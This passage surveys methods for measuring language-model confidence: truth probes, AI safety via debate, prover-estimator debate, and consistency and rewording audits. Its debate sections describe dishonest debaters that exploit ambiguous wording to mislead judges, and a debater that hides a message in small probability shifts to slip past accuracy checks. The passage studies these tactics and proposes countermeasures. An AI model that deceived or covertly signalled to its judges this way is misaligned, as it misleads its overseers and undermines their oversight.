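Anyone comparing prompts or model versions also needs to decide whether to retrain the probe for each. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 prompts and trained a new probe on the exchanges with allies for each prompt. The probes' AUROCs for detecting truth in exchanges with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 without retraining, so most of the apparent effect of the prompts came from retraining.

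Balancing the known properties does not remove unknown ones. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on likelihood, character's belief and compliance, but only 0.171 on role-played replies that shared a prompt. It is therefore worth leaving at least one type of wording and one type of prompt out of training and reporting the AUROC on those separately.

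## Judging claims through debate

Training a truth probe requires claims that people can label, but some claims are too hard for people to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed handling such claims by training two AI systems to argue over a question in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't answer the question alone tell which argument fails.

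Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy to complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

A debate seems a natural source of confidence in a claim because it ends in a verdict on that claim, but the confidence may reflect the wording rather than the claim in three cases. A debater may use one phrase in two senses, software may take the judge's confidence from the probability of an answer token, and some forms of debate assign probabilities to smaller claims that a debater has worded.

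### When a phrase changes its meaning

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role, using tricky physics questions. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, so the team made debaters split their arguments into short claims and argue about one at a time.

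Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, so dishonest debaters could choose whichever meaning suited the current challenge. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, for example, "the iceberg" included the air in one step and excluded it in another. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this took a lot of space and didn't reliably work.

The museum can serve as a simpler example. Suppose it held a founding ceremony in 1978 and first admitted the public in 1987. A dishonest debater wants the judge to believe that people could visit in 1978, and argues in two steps that both use the word "opened":

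| Meaning of "opened" | Step 1: "The museum opened in 1978" | Step 2: "If it opened in 1978, people could visit that year" |
|---|---|---|
| Held its founding ceremony | True | False |
| Admitted the public | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But the opponent can answer the honest debater's attack on step 1 by saying that "opened" meant the ceremony, and an attack on step 2 by saying that it meant admitting the public. Suppose the judge has a credence of 0.95 in a step under the meaning that makes it true and 0.05 under the meaning that makes it false. A judge who misses the switch multiplies 0.95 by 0.95 and gets about 0.90. A judge who keeps to one meaning gets 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

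The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answers to the judge. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that protects that step. If it answers that "opened" means the ceremony, the honest debater attacks step 2, and if it answers that the word means admitting the public, the honest debater attacks step 1. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

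Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed an approximation that relies on good faith. When an answer surprised the questioner, the players would go back to the earlier round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. Cross-examination seemed to help in several debates, but the team had stopped making statistical comparisons by then, so the evidence is a handful of examples. The team also worried that cross-examination rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponents but predictable to their own copies, which might keep training from stabilizing.

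Copying a language model is easy, since the software can rerun it from any point in the transcript. But someone still has to decide whether the copies' answers agree. If one copy's answer contains "admitted the public" and another's contains "let visitors in", a program that compares strings would wrongly mark an honest debater as inconsistent. Cross-examination therefore needs a rule for grouping wordings by meaning, as sampling does.

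Language models also win debates by exploiting ambiguity. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 12 debates on TruthfulQA questions that their strongest judge got wrong. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that supported the wrong answer. By contrast, the judge's own mistakes in logic caused 11 of the 12 failures they read on artificial logic puzzles. They read only failed debates, so these counts don't show how often ambiguity decides a debate.

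### What a judge's verdict measures

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with model judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

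| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures show how often the judge chose the right answer, but not whether its confidence was accurate. Khan and colleagues measured the model judge's confidence by converting GPT-4-Turbo's log-probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" to probabilities that add up to 1. The judge was consistently overconfident. They also report that in 25% of cases it remained more than 98% confident even though swapping the answers' positions reversed its verdict. It isn't clear whether the 25% is a share of all debates or only of those where the verdict changed.

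If the judge assigns 98% to one answer, then 98% to the other when their order is swapped, cancelling out its preference for a position leaves each answer at 50%. The researchers expected GPT-4's base version to be better calibrated, but it always chose "A".

The human judges stated their confidence directly, on a scale from 5% to 95%, and were somewhat underconfident. After Khan and colleagues discarded the verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

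Khan and colleagues controlled for answer order by having the model judge each debate twice, with the debaters swapped. Kenton and colleagues, who tested debate on nine tasks, found that judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debate than in the other set-ups. They randomised the order, and consider this sufficient because judging in both orders made no significant difference to their average accuracy. That is reasonable for a score averaged over many questions, since a preference for one position will favour the right answer as often as the wrong one. But randomising doesn't remove the bias from a single verdict, which is all that someone has if they want a confidence in one claim.

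The order of speakers can strongly affect how accurately judges decide debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right in 63% of debates when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 debates without a deliberately planted bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. Overall accuracy was about 52%, little better than chance. If the true side had always spoken first, the judges would have appeared able to find the truth.

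Control over the wording of the arguments is weaker. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words because their model judge favoured longer ones. They also found that the judge was less accurate when it read the debaters' arguments and quotations than when it saw only the quotations, so the prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the order and the judge's instructions, among other things, but none of these tests reworded a finished debate. Neither study therefore shows how often a paraphrase would reverse a verdict.

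The wording of the instructions can matter too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve coding or logic problems, a second criticise the solution and a weaker judge mark it right or wrong. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. With the main prompt, debate raised the score for one pair of Qwen models by 14.0 points over consultancy, but with a simpler prompt it raised it by only 7.3. Debate helped in three of five pairings, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

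Researchers should rule out two other explanations before attributing a verdict to the debate. The judge may have already known the answer, which is why *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of the judges' beliefs before the debate. The software may also have misread the judge's reply or substituted a default. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that structured debate can substantially change a model judge's decisions, but that attributing the change to the arguments requires logs of how the software extracted each verdict.

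### Debaters who both expect to win

One could also ask the debaters how confident they are. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of a model's three speeches, they had it privately rate its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

| Set-up | Average after first speech | Average after last speech |
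|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model, told that they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies of one model, told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%, whatever each debater knows. The models began too confident, and their confidence rose after they read the opposing arguments. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides' final bets put their own chance of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for a single debate, because each model made its final bet without seeing its opponent's last speech. Two debaters with different information can both expect to win, so the averages are better evidence of overconfidence.

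Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more. Newer models may be less overconfident. A debater's estimate of its chance of winning differs from its credence in the claim it defends. It can be sure that the claim is false and still expect to persuade the judge.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

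A different use of probabilities in debate comes from work on *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But identifying the false claim requires finding a factor, which may take far more computation than either debater has. If the honest debater has to point to the false claim, the dishonest one will usually win.

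Their solution is to let the honest debater express uncertainty instead. They call the debaters Alice, the *prover*, and Bob, the *estimator*. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
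3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The program works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the current claim and compares this with his earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice chooses the subclaim to debate next, and the steps from 2 onwards repeat.
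6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives "the museum opened in 1987" a probability of 0.60, and Alice says this is too low. She offers two subclaims that together would establish the claim: a newspaper reported the opening that year, and the report was accurate. If Bob gives a probability of 0.81 that both are true, Alice gains 0.21 on average and Bob loses the same amount. If he gives 0.50, she loses 0.10. Rewards grow each round, so a debater can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

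Bob no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob can assign a probability of 0.9 to each subclaim and 0 to all ten being true. These probabilities are coherent because he is certain that exactly one subclaim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses next, she probably can't show that 0.9 is far off, so she gains little.

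Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average payoff roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. He doesn't need much more computation than Alice if each round has few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice also needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. They call this condition *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

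P(the main claim's answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. Now suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true. If each subclaim were wrong a tenth of the time, and no two were wrong at once, the main claim would always be wrong, so ρ = 10.

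Without the condition, Bob could defeat a correct argument by giving a badly wrong probability for the main claim and defending it with subclaim probabilities that are each only slightly wrong. Alice would know he was wrong overall, but could collect only a tiny reward for any one error. The protocol can't distinguish her delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept rejecting some correct arguments as the safer mistake. They suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer and keeping this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

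Sensitive arguments also make training slow. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the debate. For a depth of 3, that is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ = 10.

These are theorems about idealised players, not tests of language models. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that introduced a mistake into the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects this by limiting the error in each subclaim's own probability.

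### Two wordings of one subclaim

The proofs treat each subclaim as a question with one correct answer. They don't cover the case where Bob gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same subclaim, but the rules suggest what would happen. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.9 to "the museum first admitted the public in 1987". Alice chooses this subclaim and offers the paraphrase "visitors could first enter the museum in 1987" as its only support. If she can predict that Bob will give the paraphrase 0.7, she says that 0.9 is too high and gains 0.2 on average.

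Training should therefore push Bob to remove differences that Alice can predict, though differences she can't predict may remain. Until the predictable ones are gone, Alice can earn rewards from Bob's sensitivity to wording even when her original answer is wrong, so her reward is a worse guide to whether she is right.

If both wordings appear in the same round, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 are coherent only if Bob doubts that they make the same claim, as he might if they use different names for one drug. Stability limits how much errors caused by wording can change the main claim's probability. If wording makes each subclaim's probability wrong by 0.05, the error in the main claim's probability can't exceed 0.20 when ρ = 4, but it can reach 0.50 when ρ = 10.

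Ambiguity is a separate problem. If Alice's subclaim is true in one sense and supports the main claim in another, it has no single correct answer, and the theorem doesn't apply. The last round includes a partial safeguard similar to cross-examination, in which a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate has to supply the evidence that people will judge. Alice therefore can't adapt that evidence to a change of meaning made during the debate.

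### What accurate probabilities can still convey

A debater's stated probabilities may not be its best estimates, even when the right side wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* for an earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*. One debater states a probability for each step of a long computation, and the program uses that probability to draw the step's result at random. The opponent may dispute any step, and the judge checks only the disputed step. Because the checks rely on samples, they have to tolerate small errors.

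A debater can use this tolerance to send a message. In one of Holland and colleagues' examples, a debater arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. In their mathematical version, the debater raises every probability slightly if a hidden statement is true and lowers it slightly if it is false. They prove that small enough shifts barely change the chance of winning. But the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reaches a limit set by how uncertain the hidden statement was.

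The proof covers only shifts below 1/2,400, or about 0.0004, even in the most favourable case. Ignoring constant factors, a debater would need nearly six million steps with shifts of that size to reveal most of the answer to a yes-or-no question. The result is therefore more useful for showing what accuracy checks fail to rule out than for estimating how much current debates leak. The proof concerns shifts in numbers rather than choices between paraphrases, though a debater who can choose among true wordings has a similar freedom.

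Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps, because random errors tend to cancel in an average but a constant shift does not. In the same favourable case, averaging over 10,000 steps would expose shifts of 1/15,000 or more. When the claim is true, an honest debater would still win at least 60% of the time, while one who made such shifts would win less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more, and smaller shifts can still go unnoticed.

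## Checking that a number is about the claim

Debate, sampling, probes and the other methods each produce a number that may or may not measure confidence in the claim. Comparing the number with correct answers is a necessary check, but it may not be enough, because most test sets word each claim in only one way. A score that depends on the wording can therefore look calibrated. For example, if the true sentences in a test use more familiar phrases than the false ones, a score that rewards familiar phrases will do well until someone rewords the sentences.

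Auditors can check whether a score is about the claim by changing one thing at a time and recording how the score changes. Most of these checks don't require knowing the correct answer, so people can also run them on questions nobody can answer yet.

### Changing the wording, the claim and the evidence

Start with a claim and its score, then make three kinds of change:

- *Reword the claim without changing what it says.* The score should stay the same.
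- *Change the claim but keep most of the words*, by adding "not" or swapping a fact. The score should move.
- *Keep the claim and add evidence to the prompt.* The score should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence and ignore irrelevant text.

The table shows checks of three scores, using invented numbers. One score is always 0.50. Another comes from the string probability of the sentence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The third is the model's stated confidence, averaged over several runs.

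| Claim, and any added evidence | What the score should do | Constant | String-based | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1987" | – | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| "1987 was the year the museum opened" | Stay the same | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| "The museum did not open in 1987" | Equal 1 minus the original score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| "The museum opened in 1978" | Not exceed 1 minus the original score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
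| "The museum opened in 1987, in a former mill" | Not exceed the original score | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Original claim, after a 1987 newspaper report of the opening | Rise | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Original claim, after a 1978 photograph of visitors inside | Fall | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Original claim, after the café menu | Stay the same | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The constant score passes the rewording test because it never changes. It also passes the checks on the negation, the other date and the added detail, and it can be calibrated if it equals the average accuracy. In this table, it fails only the checks that add supporting or opposing evidence. It would also fail if a third opening date were added, because three dates at 0.50 each add up to 1.50 and at most one can be right.

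The string-based score changes by 0.27 when only the wording changes, but by 0.04 and 0.02 when the sentence makes a different claim. It rises after both the supporting report and the opposing photograph, as it would if any text about the opening made the sentence more predictable. It passes the check on the former mill only because longer strings are less probable.

The stated confidence does well except on the former mill. Adding a detail to a claim can't make it more probable, though it may make it sound more convincing.

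A real audit needs many claims and some care in choosing them:

- *Measure the noise.* Run the unchanged prompt several times, and count only changes larger than the differences between those runs.
- *Use rewordings that any speaker would accept.* If a rewording swaps one drug name for another, a gap may reflect reasonable doubt about whether they are the same drug.
- *Choose claims with scores far from 0.5 for the negation test.* At 0.5, a correct score and one that ignores "not" give the same result.
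- *Swap facts the model should know.* A model that knows nothing about the museum may reasonably give 1987 and 1978 the same low score. Putting the relevant fact in the prompt avoids this problem.
- *Negate the whole claim.* The negation of "All the galleries opened in 1987" is "Not all the galleries opened in 1987", not "No galleries opened in 1987".

Rewording tests have exposed weaknesses in reward models (reWordBench) and in truth probes (Haller and colleagues). Those studies mostly measured how far accuracy fell. Recording each claim's score before and after rewording gives more information, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold for counting an answer as right.

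### Sums that have to hold

For any claims A and B, coherent credences satisfy

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the museum opening in 1987 and 0.90 to it opening in a former mill, the probability that both are true must lie between 0.60 and 0.70.

Evidence has to obey a sum as well:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

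Suppose an unopened archive box has a 50% chance of containing the 1987 newspaper report. If finding the report would raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.88, not finding it must lower confidence to 0.52, so that the average stays at 0.70. A score that rises when the report is found but stays at 0.70 when it isn't is incoherent, even though it never moves in the wrong direction.

Forecasts suit these checks because nobody has the answers yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied them to GPT-4 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and found that the sports records it forecast could be worse for a later year than for an earlier one. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations by the profit a trader could make from them. The string-based score above gives 0.62 to 1987 and 0.60 to 1978. If a forecaster bought a bet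 on each date for £0.62 and £0.60, with each bet paying £1 if its date was right, the seller would collect £1.22 and pay out at most £1.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore help compare forecasters before the events happen. But a forecaster could earn a good consistency score by adjusting its probabilities to agree with one another, without learning anything about the events. Smolin and Wilder found strong models to be quite coherent, so these checks may reveal fewer faults in them.

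### How confidence responds to evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models change their confidence as Bayesian theory requires. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school maths, adding passages that supported the correct answer, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

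| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Original supporting passage | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| About half of that passage | 0.948 | 82.0% |
| Original passage plus half as many false sentences | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| False version of the passage | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 0.861 | 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.902 | 88.0% |

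Supporting evidence raised confidence for both models on all three subjects. False evidence had less consistent effects, and irrelevant passages often lowered confidence, although they should have left it unchanged. Irrelevant passages did less harm when they came from a different subject.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles only in part. However, they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so the claim could change along with the evidence. In their illustration, a model given the correct passage answers that animal cells convert food to energy in mitochondria, with confidence 0.9. After the false passage, it answers "chloroplasts", with confidence 0.8. The 0.8 is confidence in a different claim rather than reduced confidence in mitochondria, and a model that trusted the false passage should be fairly sure of that claim. A stricter test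 would measure confidence in mitochondria every time.

The same problem affects the most striking result, in which a falsified solution raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on maths problems from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The 0.93 confidence is badly calibrated, but the model may have updated correctly on evidence it had no reason to distrust.

Irrelevant passages lowered both GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence and its accuracy on science questions by about 14 percentage points. The drop in confidence was appropriate if the number is a forecast of the model's own accuracy, but a mistake if it is a credence in a fixed claim, because the passage gave no reason to doubt the claim.

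Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the evidence was, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. More reliable evidence raised stated confidence and agreement between samples, but didn't consistently raise confidence based on token probabilities. In the stated-confidence results, authoritative sources and extra detail were associated with lower accuracy. Both models are now old, so the study is more useful as a design for an audit than as a description of current models.

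### Dixon's semantic map

Dixon's method builds several of these checks into the score itself. Its *semantic map* turns the probabilities of phrases into probabilities of states of the world, such as a patient's need for urgent care:

1. *Declare the states and their phrases before testing.* The states might be urgent, routine and insufficient information. Any phrase that fits none of them goes into an unmatched category.
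2. *Add up the phrase probabilities for each state.* In Dixon's example, urgent gets 0.60, routine 0.25, insufficient information 0.10 and unmatched phrases 0.05.
3. *Set the unmatched probability aside and rescale the rest.* Dividing by 0.95 gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The 0.05 stays in the report as a warning.
4. *Calibrate on other cases.* The program takes the logarithm of each state's probability divided by that of the last state, here 1.79 and 0.92. It applies a linear correction fitted on cases with known reference probabilities, then converts the results back. In the example this gives 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.
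5. *Test the whole procedure on new cases*, without changing the states, phrases or correction afterwards.

The unmatched probability matters because rescaling magnifies mistakes. Let *e* be the total probability affected by phrases in the wrong group and by errors in calculating probabilities, and let *m* be the least probability that the declared states receive. Dixon proves that, when *e* is smaller than *m*,

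total error across the rescaled state probabilities ≤ 2*e* / *m*

If *e* is 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when the states receive 0.80 of the probability and 0.30 when they receive 0.20. Two estimates can therefore be identical after rescaling even though one deserves much less trust.

Dixon tested the method on simulated cases where the probabilities of three states were known exactly, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. For each model, Dixon used 240 cases to fit the correction and kept 100 for the final test. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. With only two states, that is about the divergence between giving one of them a probability of 50% and giving it 75%, so the estimates were informative but not precise. Error margins meant to cover 90% of new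 cases covered 94% and 90%, respectively.

Running the same prompt again would barely have helped, because differences between runs made up less than 2% of the squared error for either model.

Smaller experiments changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | What should happen | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Estimate stays within a preset margin | 93.8% of runs | 100% of runs |
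| Evidence moved before the definitions of the states | Estimate stays within the same margin | 70.8% of runs | 81.3% of runs |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Little movement | 0.017 on average | 0.008 on average |
| Evidence removed | Error rises | By 0.173 | By 0.200 |
| One piece of evidence replaced by contradictory evidence | Estimate moves in the right direction | 95.8% of runs | 100% of runs |

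The scores mostly stayed the same under paraphrasing and changed in response to evidence, but changing the order of the prompt often changed them too. Anyone who calibrates a score with one prompt layout should therefore recalibrate if the layout changes. The percentages come from only 24 cases for paraphrase and order, and 12 for contradictory evidence, with two runs each. Dixon also chose the contradictory evidence that should change the answer most, so this test doesn't show whether the scores respond correctly to weak evidence.

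The models in these simulations could reply only with three fixed codes, which received nearly all the probability. The experiments therefore tested calibration and sensitivity to the prompt, but not whether the map can group free text correctly. Dixon notes that repeating a measurement can't reveal a mistaken grouping, because every repetition contains the same mistake. Someone has to inspect the groups or try other defensible groupings.

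### What each point of measurement leaves out

Which checks a score is likely to fail depends partly on where in the model the software takes it from. Liang and colleagues distinguish four points, in the order in which the model computes them:

| Point of measurement | What the next step discards |
|---|---|
| Updates that each component adds to the activations | Which component contributed what |
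| Activations | Their overall scale |
| Token probabilities | How the model words its answer |
| Probabilities of meanings | – |

A score can detect a property only if the values used to compute it contain information about that property. Suppose a model gives the same answer twice, once by using a supplied document and once from memory. If the probabilities over meanings are the same both times, no score computed from them alone can distinguish the two cases. Attributing the answer to the document requires looking at the component updates.

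However, the later steps lose little of the information useful for detecting wrong answers. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered correctly. The classifiers based on meaning used 20 sampled answers. The others also used information from the earlier points in a single run.

| Question set | AUROC, meanings only | AUROC, all four points |
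|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.871–0.884 | 0.900–0.910 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.893–0.922 | 0.913–0.960 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.768–0.796 | 0.775–0.807 |

Some improvement was to be expected because the larger sets of information contained the smaller ones, so the size of the improvement, which was small, is more informative. Variation in wording within one meaning was also only weakly related to correctness, which supports discarding it by pooling. Activations helped most with the model's confident errors, where sampling is weakest.

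If answers are grouped correctly by meaning, a score based on those groups can't depend on how the model words an answer, though it can still depend on how the question is worded. Scores based on activations or token probabilities contain information about wording, so the rewording test matters most for them.

Published results often omit even the basic comparison of scores with accuracy. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested whether scores predict correct answers. But 81 of those 146 reported only how well the scores rank answers, not how well calibrated the scores are.

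### When the measures disagree

Suppose 1987 appears in six of ten sampled answers, the model's stated confidence in it is 90%, and P(True) is 0.75. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine whether there is a fact about which figure is the model's real confidence.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to report their own confidence honestly, which calibrated figures don't guarantee, because a model could produce them by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour, and find it plausible but unproven that models have such states. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but they could also do this if the model had desires whose strength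 happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation of truth need not include a degree of confidence.

Keeling and Street also argue that present techniques might fail to measure credences even if models have them. A stated percentage is one random draw from several percentages the model might have written, and the spread of sampled answers depends on settings the user chooses. They suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded as the least arbitrary setting, but see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should reveal credences.

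Converting token probabilities into a credence requires a rule, and the paper rejects the three obvious ones. Suppose a model is asked whether the museum opened in 1987 and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.15, "Unsure" 0.05 and irrelevant words 0.05.

| Rule | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores "Sure", which means the same |
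| Total for all words of agreement | 0.60 | Irrelevant words take some of the probability, so agreement and denial don't add up to 1 |
| Agreement divided by agreement plus denial | 0.80 | Ignores "Probably" and "Unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim |

The last rule is close to the definition of credence that Hofweber and colleagues proposed the same year. Adding "Probably" to the sum wouldn't fix that rule, because there is no obvious way to combine a 0.15 chance of saying "probably" with a 0.60 chance of agreeing. All three rules also have the same weakness as that definition, because their results can change when someone rewords the question.

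The argument from randomness is the weakest of these, since averaging many stated percentages removes most of the random variation. The argument from wording is stronger, but an audit can measure how much a score changes across a wide range of rewordings. If it barely changes, the choice of wording matters little.

Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted strong models' decisions and bets from the models' other replies. Many economists hold that a credence is whatever number best summarises an agent's choices, and on that view the result supports attributing credences to these models. It doesn't establish that the models have an internal state of the kind Keeling and Street describe.

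Someone who needs a confidence in the opening date can choose a score without settling the matter. They can drop any score that fails the audit and compare the rest on similar questions with known answers, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Agreement between two scores is not enough to show that either is accurate, because both may reflect the same falsehood the model learned in training.

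Disagreement between the two scores can also be informative. Suppose that on 100 such questions, the samples agreed about 60% of the time, the model stated about 90% confidence, and the leading answer was right on 65. The confidence to report for 1987 is then 0.65, give or take 9 percentage points, which differs from both scores. Without such questions, there is no way to tell which of the original figures is closest to the truth, so a user should report each with its method and look for the date in the museum's own records.
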